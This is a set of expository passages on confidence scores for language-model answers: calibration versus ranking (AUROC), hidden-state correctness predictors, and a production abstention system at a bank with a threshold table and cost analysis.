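At 95% accuracy, the score with an AUROC of 0.88 allowed about three times as many answers to be released as the next-best score, which had an AUROC of 0.80. The three best-calibrated scores allowed almost none. Stated confidence took only 8 distinct values, most of them near the model's overall accuracy, which keeps the calibration error low but prevents a threshold from separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Rescaling cut the hidden-state predictor's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its ranking of the answers.

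At the 95% target, 43% of the answers sent to human reviewers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so the review was better targeted. The advantage was smaller on six other question sets, where the model answered 65% of questions correctly. Even with a threshold chosen on those same answers, the hidden-state predictor allowed only 20.7% of answers to be released at 95% accuracy, and no other score allowed more than 0.4%.

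*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla et al., 2025) describes a system that Capital One runs in production. Customer-support agents ask questions about internal procedures, and a language model answers from documents that a search engine retrieves. A small network, trained on answers graded by experts, uses the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over each answer to estimate whether it is correct. The network's AUROC was 0.772.

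| Threshold | Answers shown | Shown answers that are correct | Correct answers that are shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 85.6% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 70.1% | 95% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 48.0% | 97% | 52% |

Huang and colleagues highlight the threshold of 0.5, which halves the error rate. The lenient threshold of 0.1 achieves most of that reduction while hiding half as many answers. By the table's figures, about four in five of the answers hidden at 0.5 were correct. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 hides roughly nine more right answers for every additional wrong one, though rounding makes that ratio imprecise. By the cost rule, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if showing an agent a wrong answer does about nine times as much harm as showing a right one does good. That may well be true in a bank, but the paper doesn't estimate the harm or the good.
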